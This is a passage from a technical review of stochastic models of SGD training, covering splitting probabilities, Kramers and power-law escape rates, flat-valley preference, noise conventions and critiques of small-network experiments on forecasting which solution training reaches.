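Let q(x) be the probability that a run now at x reaches b before it reaches a, where a and b lie well inside the two valleys. A short time dt later the run is at x + dx, and its probability of reaching b first is q(x + dx). The average of q(x + dx) over all possible moves must equal q(x). Since dx has mean A dt and mean square 2D dt, a Taylor series gives

A q′ + D q″ = 0, with q(a) = 0 and q(b) = 1

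*Non-Equilibrium Dynamics and First-Passage Properties of Stochastic Processes* (2025) calls q the splitting probability and obtains its equation from the backward Fokker-Planck equation, which describes how an outcome depends on the starting point. *How Fluctuations Control Chiral Symmetry Breaking in Reacting Mixtures of Chiral Molecules* (2026) applies the same approach to mixtures of left-handed and right-handed molecules. The solution is

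q(x) = ∫ₐˣ s(z) dz / ∫ₐᵇ s(z) dz, where s(z) = exp(−∫ₐᶻ (A/D) du)

Only the ratio A/D appears. Doubling both coefficients makes runs move faster but does not change where they go.

For a constant drift v on the interval from −1 to 1, a run that starts at 0 reaches the right end first with probability 1/(1 + e^(−v/D)). If v/D = 1, this probability is 0.731. A drift estimate that is 30% too low gives 0.668, and one that is 30% too high gives 0.786. With 100 test runs, the observed share has a standard error of 4.4 percentage points, so 100 runs would probably not be enough to detect either error.

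Near a hilltop at x = 0, the drift is cx, where c is the strength of the push away from the top. If the valleys are far away compared with √(D/c), the probability of ending on the right is q(x) = Φ(x√(c/D)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With c = 1 and D = 0.05, this probability is 67% for a run at x = 0.1 and 99% for a run at x = 0.5. An error in the drift estimate near the top moves the estimated hilltop. If the drift estimate is 0.1 too high throughout this region, the forecast for a run at the true top is 67% instead of 50%. An error of 0.01 shifts the forecast by about two percentage points. By the formula for the variance of the drift estimate, a standard error of 0.1 takes about 100 recorded steps near the top, and a standard error of 0.01 takes about 10,000.

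A lag that is too long also distorts the ratio A/D. At this hilltop, with η = 0.1 and a lag of ten steps, the uncorrected estimates of the slope and diffusion are 1.59 and 0.136, while the true values are 1 and 0.05. The estimated ratio is therefore 42% too low, which lowers the forecast for a run at 0.3 from 91% to 85%. In the valley of the earlier worked example, the same lag makes the ratio 41% too high.

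With several variables, q obeys the same kind of equation, but A is a vector and D is a matrix. *Continuous-time Random Walks for the Numerical Solution of Stochastic Differential Equations* (2015) replaces the diffusion with a random walk on a grid. The value of q at each grid point is then the average of its values at the neighbouring points, weighted by the rates at which the walk jumps to them, so finding q means solving a linear system with one equation per grid point.

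Training also stops after a fixed time, and the drift A and diffusion D change along the way. The commitment probability q then depends on time as well, and satisfies ∂q/∂t + A q′ + D q″ = 0, which we solve backwards from the end of training. A run may now end in either valley or still be between them when training stops.

### Kramers' escape rate

Suppose that a run has settled in a valley and D is the same everywhere. Runs that stay in the valley have a density close to exp(−L/D), so the density at the hilltop is lower than at the bottom by a factor of exp(−ΔL/D), where ΔL is the height of the barrier. Dividing the flow of runs over the top by the number of runs in the valley gives Kramers' formula for the escape rate:

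k = (√(h|hₛ|) / 2π) exp(−ΔL/D)

h is the curvature at the bottom and hₛ is the negative curvature at the top. The formula holds only when the barrier is much higher than D.

The escape rate depends exponentially on the barrier, so a small error in the barrier changes the rate a lot. If ΔL/D is 10, a 20% error in ΔL changes the rate by a factor of e² ≈ 7.4. With h = 1, hₛ = −1 and η = 0.1, a run at this ratio escapes about once every 1.4 million steps and has a 7% chance of escaping within 100,000 steps. That chance is 41% if the true barrier is 20% lower and 1% if it is 20% higher.

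Rigorous bounds are too loose to replace this formula. *Is Stochastic Gradient Descent Effective?* (Barbieri, Bonforte and Ibarrondo, 2025) proves lower and upper bounds on the mean time to leave a region. The bounds hold even if most directions have no noise, as happens when a network has more parameters than training examples. The upper bound only needs some noise along one fixed direction. For a parabola with h = 1 and D = 0.05, and runs that start at the bottom and leave at a distance of 1, the lower bound is 10 units of training time and the upper bound is about 10⁶⁹. The exact mean is about 6,500.

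### Noise that grows with the loss

Uniform noise is a poor model of SGD. In a network trained on squared error, an example's gradient is its output error times the gradient of the output, so larger errors produce larger gradients and more noise. Mori, Ziyin and colleagues (2021), in *Power-law escape rate of SGD*, derive that near a minimum with Hessian H

Σ ≈ (2L/B) H

The derivation assumes that the size of an example's error is unrelated to its output gradient. In networks trained on small images, the noise was roughly proportional to the loss late in training but not early on.

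With one parameter, this noise gives D = ηhL/B, and so A/D = −(B/ηh)(log L)′. Runs therefore choose between valleys as if they moved with constant noise on the logarithm of the loss. The escape rate depends on the ratio of the loss Lₛ at the top to the loss L* at the bottom:

k = (√(h|hₛ|) / 2π) (Lₛ/L*)^−(B/(ηh) + 1 − n/2)

Here n is the number of directions with substantial curvature, and h and hₛ are the curvatures along the escape path. A larger h or n makes the exponent smaller, so SGD escapes sharp minima faster.

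The table compares the two laws for B/(ηh) = 10 and n = 1, with D in Kramers' law set to its value at the bottom of the valley.

| Loss at the top | Kramers' factor | Power-law factor |
|---|---|---|
| 2 L* | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 1,450 |
| 3 L* | 1 in 485 million | 1 in 102,000 |

The power law gives faster escape because the noise strengthens as a run climbs the barrier. It is also less sensitive to the barrier. In the first row, a 20% error in the barrier changes the rate by a factor of about three. At zero loss there is no noise, so a run cannot escape, but Kramers' formula with a constant D would still give a nonzero rate.

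Mori and colleagues tested the power law on a network with ten hidden neurons that had settled at a loss of about 0.035. They varied the learning rate and batch size and measured how long the loss took to climb to various thresholds, averaging over 100 runs. The times matched the formula with h = 95.6 and n = 9. They chose n = 9 because it gave the best match, though the Hessian's eigenvalues suggested about ten. The test does not show whether a run that reaches the threshold then settles in another valley.

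*Dynamic of Stochastic Gradient Descent with State-Dependent Noise* (2020) also finds that escape time grows polynomially with barrier height if the noise depends on the parameters. For one kind of heavy-tailed noise, in which rare jumps can clear the barrier at once, escape time depends on the width of the valley and not on the barrier's height. For Gaussian noise, the general formula for q with a fitted D(x) covers both uniform and varying noise, but the fit has to be accurate on the way up the barrier as well as at the bottom of the valley.

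### Large deviations

The formulas above start from the Langevin equation. The theory of large deviations can instead estimate the probability of rare sequences of SGD steps directly. Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2024), in *What is the long-run distribution of stochastic gradient descent?*, assign each path a cost, so that a run follows the path with a probability of about exp(−cost/η). If the gradient noise is Gaussian with variance σ² in every direction, the cost is

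∫ |dθ/dt + ∇L|² / (2σ²) dt

For small learning rates η, the probability that training follows a path is roughly exp(−S/η), where S is the path's action. The action is zero for a path that follows the gradient downhill. With isotropic Gaussian noise of constant variance σ², it is at least 2ΔL/σ² for a path that climbs a barrier of height ΔL, which gives the same exponent as Kramers' formula because D = ησ²/2. For non-Gaussian noise, the action depends on the full distribution of the batch gradient, not only on its variance.

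In the long run, the share of time that training spends in a valley is roughly proportional to exp(−E/η), where E is the lowest total action of paths leading to it from all the other valleys. With Gaussian noise of constant strength, E is 2L/σ² plus a constant, so the valley with the lowest loss dominates, but with other noise a different valley may dominate.

Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2025), in *The global convergence time of stochastic gradient descent in non-convex landscapes*, use the same approach to find how long SGD takes to reach the best minimum. They tested it on a function with three valleys, starting each run in the middle one. Some runs went directly to the best valley, while others first entered the valley on the far side, which was deeper than the middle one and harder to leave. The barrier out of that valley determined how the average time grew as the learning rate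 fell. Over 500 runs at each learning rate, a line with the predicted slope fitted the results nearly as well as a line with a free slope (R² of 0.97 against 0.99). The distribution of times had two peaks, roughly one for each route, so the average describes neither group well.

These results hold in the limit of a small learning rate. They give the exponent but not the factor multiplying the exponential, a limitation that *Kramers' law* (2011) notes for large-deviation proofs in general. If two valleys have equal exponents, that factor determines their relative probabilities.

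### Probability currents

In one dimension, if the density is stationary and nothing flows through the ends, there is no flow anywhere. *Macroscopically-observable probability currents in finite populations* (2013) points out that with two or more variables, runs can keep circulating while the density stays the same. The probability current measures this flow, and for SGD it is J = Ap − ∇·(Dp).

Suppose a valley is steep in the y direction and gentle in the x direction, and noise tends to push x and y up or down together. After a kick up and to the right, a run quickly falls back in y and then slowly slides back in x, completing a clockwise loop. A kick down and to the left also leads to a clockwise loop. The density is a stationary Gaussian, but runs circulate clockwise on average. If the noise acted on x and y independently, there would be no circulation.

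Adhikari, Kabakçıoğlu and colleagues (2023), in *Machine learning in and out of equilibrium*, found that the choice between drawing batches with and without replacement changes both the effective loss and the diffusion matrix. They also measured the area that SGD's path sweeps out around a minimum in a plane of two weights. The average area grew in proportion to time, as steady circulation requires. Huang and Deng describe such circulating currents as persisting after the training loss has levelled off. In *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles* (2017), the part of the drift that drives the current is always perpendicular to the gradient of the density, so it moves runs along lines of equal density.

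Currents rule out a simple potential, meaning a function whose slope gives A/D and whose barriers give the odds. Suppose runs hop between three valleys, from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3 and from 3 to 1 at a rate of 2, and in the opposite directions at a rate of 1. By symmetry, each valley holds a third of the runs, although the rates between valleys 1 and 2 alone would suggest that valley 2 holds twice as many as valley 1.

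*Landscapes of Non-gradient Dynamics Without Detailed Balance* (2010) distinguishes a local landscape, which governs hops between neighbouring valleys, from a global one, which gives the long-run density. Outcomes can be forecast even without a potential, because the equation for the commitment probability does not need one. *Generalisation of the Eyring-Kramers transition rate formula to irreversible diffusion processes* (2015) also calculates escape rates, by combining the probability that a run gets close to the pass between two valleys with the commitment probability from there.

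### Why flat valleys hold more runs

Even uniform noise favours flat valleys, because they are wider. *Generalization in Learning* (Kozyrev, Lopatin and Pechen, 2026) expresses this with the Eyring formula from chemistry, in which the rate of escape from a valley depends on its entropy as well as its depth. A wider valley has more entropy, so runs leave it more slowly. The paper also uses entropy to explain grokking. Memorising the training data is a steady descent, while finding the general solution requires a random walk through the region of zero loss. If a steady descent covers a distance in n steps, a random walk needs about n² steps. This fits the original grokking experiment, where memorising took roughly 10³ steps and generalising took roughly 10⁶. The explanation requires noise at zero loss, but batch noise disappears there.

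According to *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Large Batch Training in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2018), the long-run odds that a run is in the flatter of two equally deep valleys under uniform noise are the square root of the sharper valley's Hessian determinant divided by the flatter valley's. In one dimension, if one valley has a tenth of the curvature of the other, the odds are √10 to 1, so the flatter valley holds 76% of the runs. In 100 dimensions, if one valley is 10% sharper than the other in every direction, the odds are 117 to 1. The learning rate and batch size do not affect these odds.

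Noise that is stronger in sharp valleys produces a much larger preference. Yang and colleagues analyse this in a model with two weights, x and y. Training moves slowly along y, and the loss has two equally deep valleys in the x direction. At fixed y, a valley of flatness f has curvature 2/f, where f is f₁ for the flat valley and f₂ for the sharp one. The diffusion is Δ times the curvature, where Δ is the learning rate times a noise strength that falls as the batch size grows.

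For f₁ = 2, f₂ = 1 and a barrier of 0.5, the diffusion is Δ in the flat valley and 2Δ in the sharp one. At Δ = 0.1, the barrier is 5 times the diffusion on the flat side and 2.5 times on the sharp side, so the sharp valley is much easier to leave even though both have the same loss. Uniform noise on an effective loss with unequal depths would produce the same behaviour. With γ = f₁/f₂, the flat valley is √γ times as deep in the effective loss as in the real one, and the sharp valley is shallower by the same factor, which gives effective depths of 0.71 and 0.35 in the example.

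Yang and colleagues estimate escape rates with Kramers' method and obtain the long-run share of runs in the flat valley:

P = 1 / (1 + γ^(−1/2) exp(−barrier × (f₁ − f₂) / 2Δ))

In the example, P is 0.995 at Δ = 0.05 and 0.945 at Δ = 0.1. More noise weakens the preference because both barriers become easier to cross.

### Checking the factor in front

Solving the Itô equation directly gives a slightly different result. With y fixed there is one variable and no current, so A p = (Dp)′. Within each valley, D is constant and Dp is proportional to exp(−L/D). At the hilltop, Dp takes the same value on both sides. The two peaks are equally wide, because the variance in each is the diffusion divided by the curvature, which is Δ in both. The odds in favour of the flat valley are then

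γ exp(barrier × (f₁ − f₂) / 2Δ)

The factor γ appears because diffusion in the flat valley is lower by this factor, so the same value of Dp corresponds to a higher density there. At Δ = 0.1 the flat valley's share is 0.961 instead of 0.945.

Yang and colleagues get the √γ in their formula by estimating escape rates from the average time to reach the hilltop from each side. This treats every run that reaches the top as having crossed, but a run there can also fall back, and the chance of that differs between the two sides. Under uniform noise, their approach gives the flat valley odds of γ to 1, or a 67% chance in the example. The exact density exp(−L/D) gives odds of √γ to 1, or 59%, which matches the square-root rule for Hessian determinants. The corrected formula still favors flat valleys because that preference comes mainly from the exponential.

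### Why the convention for the noise matters

The derivation by Yang and colleagues also uses the current Ap − D∇p, with D outside the derivative, instead of the Itô current. The two currents differ whenever the noise depends on position. *Brownian motion with multiplicative noises revisited* (2013) explains that a Langevin equation with such noise is undefined until we specify where in each step to evaluate the noise strength. Itô uses the start of the step, Stratonovich the midpoint, and the isothermal convention the end. *Hidden symmetries and equilibrium properties of multiplicative white-noise stochastic processes* (2012) notes that the stationary density depends on this choice. In the example, the conventions give these odds and shares for the flat valley.

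| Convention | Odds for the flat valley | Share at Δ = 0.05 | Share at Δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itô | γ exp(…) | 0.997 | 0.961 |
| Stratonovich | √γ exp(…) | 0.995 | 0.945 |
| Isothermal | exp(…) | 0.993 | 0.924 |

Yang and colleagues' formula matches the Stratonovich row by coincidence, since their current is the isothermal one.

For a physical particle in a bath of uniform temperature, the correct stationary density is known in advance, and *State-dependent diffusion* (2007) shows which extra drift each convention needs to reproduce it. The stationary density of SGD is not known in advance, but it isn't needed to choose a convention, because the update rule already implies the Itô form. Mori and colleagues choose the Itô form for the same reason.

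Estimates from recorded runs are also in Itô form, because they average the changes from a given starting value. Using them in an isothermal equation adds a false drift of D′, the slope of the diffusion, which pushes runs towards stronger noise and so understates the share that end in flat valleys. For SGD, D′ is proportional to the learning rate and usually much smaller than the slope of the loss. But at a hilltop the slope of the loss is zero, so D′ can determine which way the forecast runs fall.

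### When the stationary density is out of reach

All these odds describe runs that have had time to cross between the valleys repeatedly. Let k₁ and k₂ be the escape rates from the flat and the sharp valley. The share P of runs in the flat valley changes as

dP/dt = k₂(1 − P) − k₁P

If the rates are constant, P approaches k₂/(k₁ + k₂) at the rate k₁ + k₂. With uniform noise, two equally deep valleys with curvatures of 1 and 10, a hilltop curvature of −1 and a barrier of 10D, the flatter valley eventually holds 76% of runs. If half of the runs start in each valley, it holds only 57% after 100,000 steps at η = 0.1, because the relaxation time is about 330,000 steps.

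Lowering the learning rate η weakens the noise, so escape rates fall exponentially. Azizian and colleagues note that the Langevin equation for SGD takes exponentially longer to settle as η shrinks, while the proofs that it tracks SGD cover only a fixed training time. The 2018 paper on large-batch training estimates that reaching the stationary density can take a time exponential in the number of parameters, and concludes that little can be learned about finite training from this density. For runs that never leave their starting basin, the predicted share ending in each basin is the share that started there.

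### Freezing

In the model of Yang and colleagues, the escape rates also change during training. As y grows, the barrier rises and both valleys become flatter, which weakens the noise, so runs cross easily at first and hardly at all later. The spread of runs within each valley adjusts within a time of 0.32, while y takes at least 42 to change appreciably, so the runs within a valley are always close to equilibrium. Crossing between valleys is much slower. With the same parameters, runs in the flat valley take about 43 on average to reach the hilltop when the barrier is five times the diffusion. From about that point on, the landscape changes faster than runs can redistribute between the valleys, and the share in each valley stops changing.

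Freezing reverses the effect of noise on the final odds. Let M be the ratio of barrier to diffusion in the sharp valley. The ratio in the flat valley is γM, so the formula of Yang and colleagues gives odds of √γ e^((γ−1)M) in favor of the flat valley. If γ = 2 and hopping freezes when M reaches 3, the flat valley holds 96.6% of the runs. Doubling Δ while keeping y the same halves M, and the share falls to 86.4%. But runs still hop at M = 1.5, and they continue until the barrier has grown enough to stop them. By then M is at least about 3 again, so the flat valley's share is at least back to about 96.6%.

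Yang and colleagues find that the value of M at freezing grows as the logarithm of √Δ, so doubling Δ raises M only slightly, to 3.35, and the share to 97.6%. Because the gain is small and the derivation treats several slowly varying factors as constants, the formula alone is weak evidence that the share rises rather than falls. Their simulations give better evidence. They ran 2,000 simulated paths at each setting, half starting on each side, and the share that ended in the flat valley rose sharply with both the learning rate and the noise strength. Some of this rise occurs because, with very weak noise, hardly any path crosses and the share stays near the initial 50%. Their experiments on small networks also found later freezing and flatter solutions with stronger noise.

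This makes some forecasts less sensitive to measurement errors than Kramers' formula suggests. If the estimated diffusion is twice the true value in both valleys, runs are predicted to freeze at a later y but at nearly the same M, and the predicted odds change by a factor of only about 1.4. An error in the contrast between the valleys matters more. With M = 3, estimating γ as 1.8 instead of 2 cuts the odds from 28 to 15. Both calculations assume that runs hop often before they freeze. If they hop rarely, the forecast depends on the initial shares and the escape rates, and a 20% error in the barrier can again change the predicted number of crossings severalfold.

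## What experiments on small networks show

A forecast of where training will end is worth computing only if it beats forecasts that need no equation. A fair test estimates drift and diffusion from one set of runs, forecasts the endpoints of other runs before those runs commit to a solution, and compares the results with three simple alternatives:

- Noise-free continuation takes a run's current weights, carries on training with the full gradient, and forecasts the solution that this reaches.
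- Past frequencies give every new run the same odds. If 60 of 100 earlier runs ended at a solution, each new run has a 60% chance of ending there.
- A rule based on η/B, the ratio that largely sets the diffusion, forecasts the outcome at a new setting from the trend across earlier settings.

### How much an equation can add

The Brier score is a common way to grade probability forecasts. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, averaged over runs, where the outcome is 1 if the run reaches the solution and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a network has two mirror-image solutions, half of the runs lean towards each, and every run has the same chance of reaching the solution it leans towards.

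| Chance of reaching the likelier solution | Perfect equation | Noise-free continuation | Past frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 0.0100 | 0.25 |

Noise-free continuation predicts the likelier solution with certainty, so it scores badly while runs are still undecided. Once that solution has a 90% chance, noise-free continuation is nearly as good as a perfect equation. An equation helps mainly in between, when runs lean one way but often change sides. Even there, the advantage is hard to detect. At 70%, it takes about 84 held-out runs to show that a perfect equation beats past frequencies by two standard errors. At 90%, it takes about 144 to show that it beats noise-free continuation. If the equation has estimation errors, it takes more runs.

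An experimenter can also estimate the best possible forecast directly by training many copies of a checkpoint on fresh batches and counting how many reach each outcome. Fifty copies give the commitment probability with a standard error of at most about seven percentage points. Comparing the fitted equation's prediction with this estimate helps separate errors in the equation from the randomness of the batches.

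Searches of papers posted since 2025, which were not exhaustive and may have missed one, found no study that estimates drift and diffusion from training runs and then forecasts the endpoints of held-out runs. Barlet and colleagues estimated both coefficients from recordings of a turbulent wake in a wind tunnel, not from training runs. Orr and Leen forecast which optimum their small networks would reach, and Ben Arous and colleagues forecast what share of runs would succeed, but both used coefficients they had computed or derived rather than estimated from runs. Each of the more recent experiments on small networks covers part of this procedure.

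### When a run commits to a solution

Yang and colleagues measured how far into a run its outcome can still change. They trained a small network on handwritten digits with η = 0.05 and B = 50, saved checkpoints, and continued training from each one with full-batch descent, the noise-free continuation listed above. Continuations from early checkpoints ended at sharper solutions with a higher test loss than continuations from later ones, so the noise had kept moving the run to new valleys after the first checkpoints.

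Yang and colleagues measure flatness as one divided by the geometric mean of the ten largest Hessian eigenvalues, so a solution whose ten largest eigenvalues are all 5 has a flatness of 0.2. To decide whether two endpoints are the same solution, they divide the number of test images that both networks misclassify by the number that at least one misclassifies. If two networks each misclassify 200 images and have 150 of those in common, their score is 150/250 = 0.6. The freezing time is the earliest checkpoint after which every pair of continuations scores above a high threshold. They report that the freezing time depends little on the threshold and agrees well with two other criteria, one based on the networks' predictions and one on the training loss.

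The freezing time is only known in hindsight, because its definition involves every later checkpoint. It also depends on the length of the recording, since a run that hops once in 10,000 steps would probably look frozen in a recording of 1,000. Its main use in forecasting is to show where an equation could help. Noise-free continuation is right almost by definition after the freezing time, so drift and diffusion can improve the forecast only before it.

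Yang and colleagues then varied the learning rate η from 0.002 to 0.1 and the batch size B from 10 to 500, with 20 runs per setting, all from the same initial weights. The freezing time, measured in training time, rose with η/B. With stronger noise, the endpoints were also farther apart and flatter on average. The team tested a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 as well, but most of their evidence comes from the digits.

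This result supports the rule based on η/B, and a fitted equation would have to predict better than that rule to be useful. It is less clear evidence for the mechanism that Yang and colleagues propose, in which longer hopping leads to flatter valleys. The stability threshold 2/η is 1,000 at the smallest learning rate and 20 at the largest, so large learning rates rule out some sharp solutions even without hopping. Yang and colleagues argue that the preference for flat valleys appears even when all the valleys are stable, and their two-valley model shows that this can happen. In the network experiments, however, hopping and the stability threshold both favor flatter valleys.

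The best test accuracy among the 20 runs improved with noise, but the best of 20 improves whenever results spread out, even if the average stays the same. Flatness grew during the noise-free continuations, but partly because of the rescaling symmetry of ReLU networks. Yang and colleagues argue that this symmetry affects all continuations alike, so the comparison between early and late checkpoints is still valid.

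The study did not measure drift or diffusion in any network. Its Fokker-Planck equation describes only the two-valley model, which assumes that the noise is proportional to the Hessian. The model and the networks agree on the direction of the trends but not numerically. The study also reports the average flatness and spread of the endpoints rather than the share of runs that reached each solution, so its results can't be compared with a forecast of those shares. Even if it had reported them, a share of 70% estimated from 20 runs would have a standard error of about ten percentage points.

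### Sensitivity at the start

Kwok and colleagues looked for the smallest change to a network that alters the outcome of training. They copied a network partway through training, changed the copy slightly, and trained both on the same batches in the same order to remove batch noise. For the image classifier ResNet-20, changing a single weight near the start was enough to produce a loss barrier between the two final networks. The same change made 0.5% of the way through training produced much smaller barriers. Halfway through, changes had to be about a tenth the size of the initial weights to have an effect.

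Matching the neurons of the two networks did not lower the barriers, and the networks' internal representations also differed. Kwok and colleagues conclude that the two copies compute different functions. A better matching method might still find a lower barrier, but they think this is unlikely because the method they used does lower barriers between networks that start from different weights.

A short list of summary variables can't capture a change in one weight out of many thousands, so their starting values can at best predict the probabilities of different outcomes, not where a single run will end. Getting those probabilities right requires accurate drift and diffusion estimates during the period when runs separate. For this network, sensitivity fell fastest in the first 0.5% of training, or 200 steps of a 40,000-step run. The diffusion was also changing then, because the learning rate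 rises for the first 2% of training. In ordinary training, runs separate over a longer period because batch noise perturbs them at every step instead of just once.

Kwok and colleagues also found that neither the distance between the weights nor the loss barrier grew exponentially during training, and that the curves for changes of different sizes were almost the same. They leave the cause open. Near a hilltop shaped like an upside-down parabola, where the drift is linear, the distance between two runs would grow exponentially, and a change 100 times smaller would stay 100 times smaller for as long as this growth lasted. A drift that is linear around a single hilltop is therefore probably too simple a model for this stage of training.

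The outcome's sensitivity also depended on the training method. Larger batches, a slower rise in the learning rate and a wider, shallower network reduced it, while the Adam optimiser and a penalty on large weights increased it. Even a wide network with a slow rise in the learning rate remained sensitive at the start of training. Drift and diffusion estimated under one training recipe may therefore fail to predict when runs separate under another.

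### Escape times that follow a simple law

Some runs get stuck in a valley of the loss and escape much later, and the escape time is easier to measure than which of many valleys a run ends up in. Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, created such traps in a deep linear network, which multiplies several weight matrices with no activation functions between them. The network can only compute a linear function, but its loss still has several valleys if it has at least three layers and training penalises large weights.

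Ersoy and Wiesner trained a three-layer network with 170 parameters on data containing two features, with strengths of 0.9 and 0.8. From random weights, it learned both in about 10 epochs. They then trained a network under a stronger penalty until it used only one feature, and reduced the penalty to 0.32. The network stayed in this state for about 5,500 epochs, then abruptly learned the second feature. A network that started with neither feature took more than 10,000 epochs to learn both, one at a time. They propose that grokking is an escape of this kind. In a version with only 25 training examples, the test error stayed high for about 1,500 epochs and then fell sharply.

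Kramers' formula predicts that the logarithm of the escape time increases linearly with 1/T, with a slope equal to the barrier height. Chemists call this relation the Arrhenius law. Here T is the effective temperature, which corresponds to the diffusion D and is proportional to η/B, the learning rate divided by the batch size. Ersoy and Wiesner measured the mean escape time over 50 runs at each of five learning rates from 0.0005 to 0.005, with a batch size of 64. A straight line fitted the logarithms of these times with an R² of 0.991.

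This is weaker evidence for a barrier than it seems, because Kramers' formula gives the escape time in units of training time, but Ersoy and Wiesner counted epochs. Every epoch has eight steps, so the same amount of training time takes ten times as many epochs at the smallest learning rate as at the largest. Even if a process had no barrier and took the same training time at every learning rate, a straight line fitted to the logarithm of its duration in epochs at these five learning rates would have an R² of 0.91.

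### A barrier fifty times too high

The slope of the fitted line implies a barrier of 0.15 ± 0.05. Ersoy and Wiesner calculate from the loss that the barrier along the lowest path out of the one-feature state is only about 0.003. They attribute the difference to the other 169 directions in parameter space, where the curvature at the top of the barrier differs from that in the one-feature state.

Their own formula for escape in many dimensions doesn't support this explanation. In it, the curvatures multiply the escape time by a factor that doesn't depend on temperature. This shifts the line up or down but doesn't change its slope, and the barrier estimate comes from the slope. Ersoy and Wiesner also take the pass to be broad compared with the valley, which makes escape faster, while the explanation would require it to be slower.

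An error in the temperature T is a more likely cause. If the assumed T is 50 times too high, the fitted barrier is also 50 times too high, and the line is just as straight. Ersoy and Wiesner set the scale of T from the total gradient noise over all parameters, but only the noise along the escape path helps a run escape, and that noise may be very weak. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (Corlouer, Semler and colleagues, 2026) derives the diffusion along each feature under simplifying assumptions and finds that it is zero when the network does not use the feature at all.

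The figure of 0.003 is doubtful too. If λ is the strength with which the network uses the second feature, Ersoy and Wiesner's formula for the loss at a penalty of 0.32 is

½(λ − 0.8)² + 0.48 λ^(2/3)

They put the top of the barrier at λ = 0.41. Solving for it gives λ = 0.093, where the loss is 0.028 higher than at λ = 0. This reduces the gap between the two barrier estimates from a factor of 50 to about five. The puzzle remains, though, because the valley on the other side, at λ = 0.34, has a loss of 0.340, compared with 0.320 at λ = 0. By this formula, the one-feature state has the lower loss at this penalty, so runs should tend to stay in it.

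Corlouer and colleagues also cite a 2023 result by Wang and Jacot that SGD noise in deep linear networks allows jumps to states with fewer features but not to states with more. Ersoy and Wiesner, however, observed escapes to states with more features. Perhaps the trapped networks still had a little weight in the direction of the missing feature, from which the feature could grow. In that case, the waiting time would depend on both the barrier and how thoroughly earlier training had removed that weight.

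A forecast from the loss surface alone would fail badly here, because the escape time depends on both the barrier height and the diffusion along the path. At T = 0.03, a barrier of 0.003 lengthens the escape time by a factor of e^0.1, or about 1.1, while a barrier of 0.15 lengthens it by a factor of e⁵, or about 150. Even the fitted barrier is imprecise, and its error of 0.05 changes the escape time at this temperature by a factor of about five. The fit summarises the five learning rates used to make it, so a better test would fit four of them and forecast the fifth. Even that would test only the forecast of when a run escapes, not where it goes next, because each trap leads to a single next state.

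### When the noise is known exactly

Researchers who add the noise themselves don't have to calibrate it. In *Charting the Topography of the Neural Network Landscape with Thermal-Like Noise* (2023), Jules, Brener and colleagues trained a network with 900 parameters to sort 300 random points into three classes. They then followed the full gradient and added noise of equal strength in all directions, so the drift was minus the gradient and the diffusion was the temperature T they had chosen.

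The loss soon settled into steady fluctuations that closely matched the prediction for a parabolic valley. The predicted average loss is ½NT, where T is the temperature and N is the number of steep directions, and Jules and colleagues found an N of 20 to 60. In a parabola, the time over which a run's position stays correlated with its earlier positions depends only on the curvature, not on T. But in the network, this time was proportional to 1/T and varied by four orders of magnitude. The Hessian eigenvalues along the runs grew in proportion to T.

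Jules and colleagues trace this to the cross-entropy loss, which falls exponentially as the network becomes more confident in a correct answer. The second derivative of e^(−z) is also e^(−z), so where the loss is about T, the curvature is also about T. Stronger noise pushes runs to places with higher loss, which are also more curved.

A parabolic drift fitted to these runs at one temperature would reproduce the loss density at that temperature but give the wrong relaxation times at another. In ordinary training, changing η/B changes the noise in a similar way. Forecasting a new setting therefore requires either new estimates or a drift that is accurate over the whole region stronger noise can reach. Jules and colleagues studied runs around one minimum, so their experiment doesn't test predictions of which solution training reaches.

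### Distributions at the end of training

Corlouer and colleagues compared a Langevin equation with real SGD all the way to the end of training. A fixed "teacher" matrix generates the data, and a deep linear network learns to reproduce it. Let w be the strength of one feature in the network, s its strength in the teacher, and L the number of layers. If the layers share each feature equally and the features don't mix, each w obeys its own equation. Without noise in the training labels, the main part of its drift and its diffusion are

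A = L (s − w) w^(2 − 2/L)

D = (η/B) L² (s − w)² w^(4 − 4/L)

with B here standing for the batch size and the noise taken per example. The diffusion is zero when the feature is absent and again when the network has learned it fully. In a four-layer network, it peaks when w is 60% of s. Corlouer and colleagues measured the diffusion during training and found the peaks roughly where the formula puts them, although the features did mix while the network was learning them.

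Experiments on small networks suggest that a peak in the noise can be used to predict when a network will finish learning a feature. But the formula for the peak contains s, the final value of w, and both w and its measured diffusion are projections onto the teacher's directions. If a network's final state is unknown, neither s nor these directions are available.

One experiment used a teacher with features of strength 1.0, 0.7 and 0.4, a learning rate of 0.005 and a batch size of one. SGD and the simulated equation both learned the features in order of strength, but SGD took about 200 units of training time to learn all three, and the equation took about 30. A forecast for a fixed stopping time, such as 30, would therefore be wrong about which features the network has learned, because the simulated network has learned all three by then and the real one has not.

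The final distribution matched the theory more closely. Because the diffusion vanishes at the solution, the theory predicts that every run ends at exactly w = 1.0 for the strongest feature, and every SGD run did. Simulating the equation gave a wider distribution than SGD, but a narrower one than a simulation with uniform noise. Corlouer and colleagues suspect that the simulation's finite time step caused the extra width, because smaller steps narrowed the distribution, but they consider this evidence weak. When they added random errors to the labels, SGD's final values spread into a roughly Gaussian shape, as the theory predicts.

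This experiment tests whether the equation describes training when its coefficients are derived from the known teacher. The equation correctly predicts the order of learning and the final function, but not the timing. Because every run ends at the same function, the experiment cannot show whether the equation would predict which of several solutions training reaches.

In *Fokker-Planck to Callan-Symanzik*, Bu, Kol and Liu (2025) trained an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input after squeezing it through a narrow middle, on images of the digits 0 to 5. One weight matrix in the middle has 200 rows of two numbers each. They treated the rows as 200 points in a plane and solved a Fokker-Planck equation for the density of those points during a single run. They used the Adam optimiser's update as the drift and set the diffusion by assumption.

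In one experiment, researchers start each epoch with the density measured at the end of the previous one and advance the equation by one epoch in 100 small steps. They then draw weight matrices from the predicted density, pass the data through them, and compare the output with that of the real layer. At epoch 5, the correlation between the two outputs was about 0.98.

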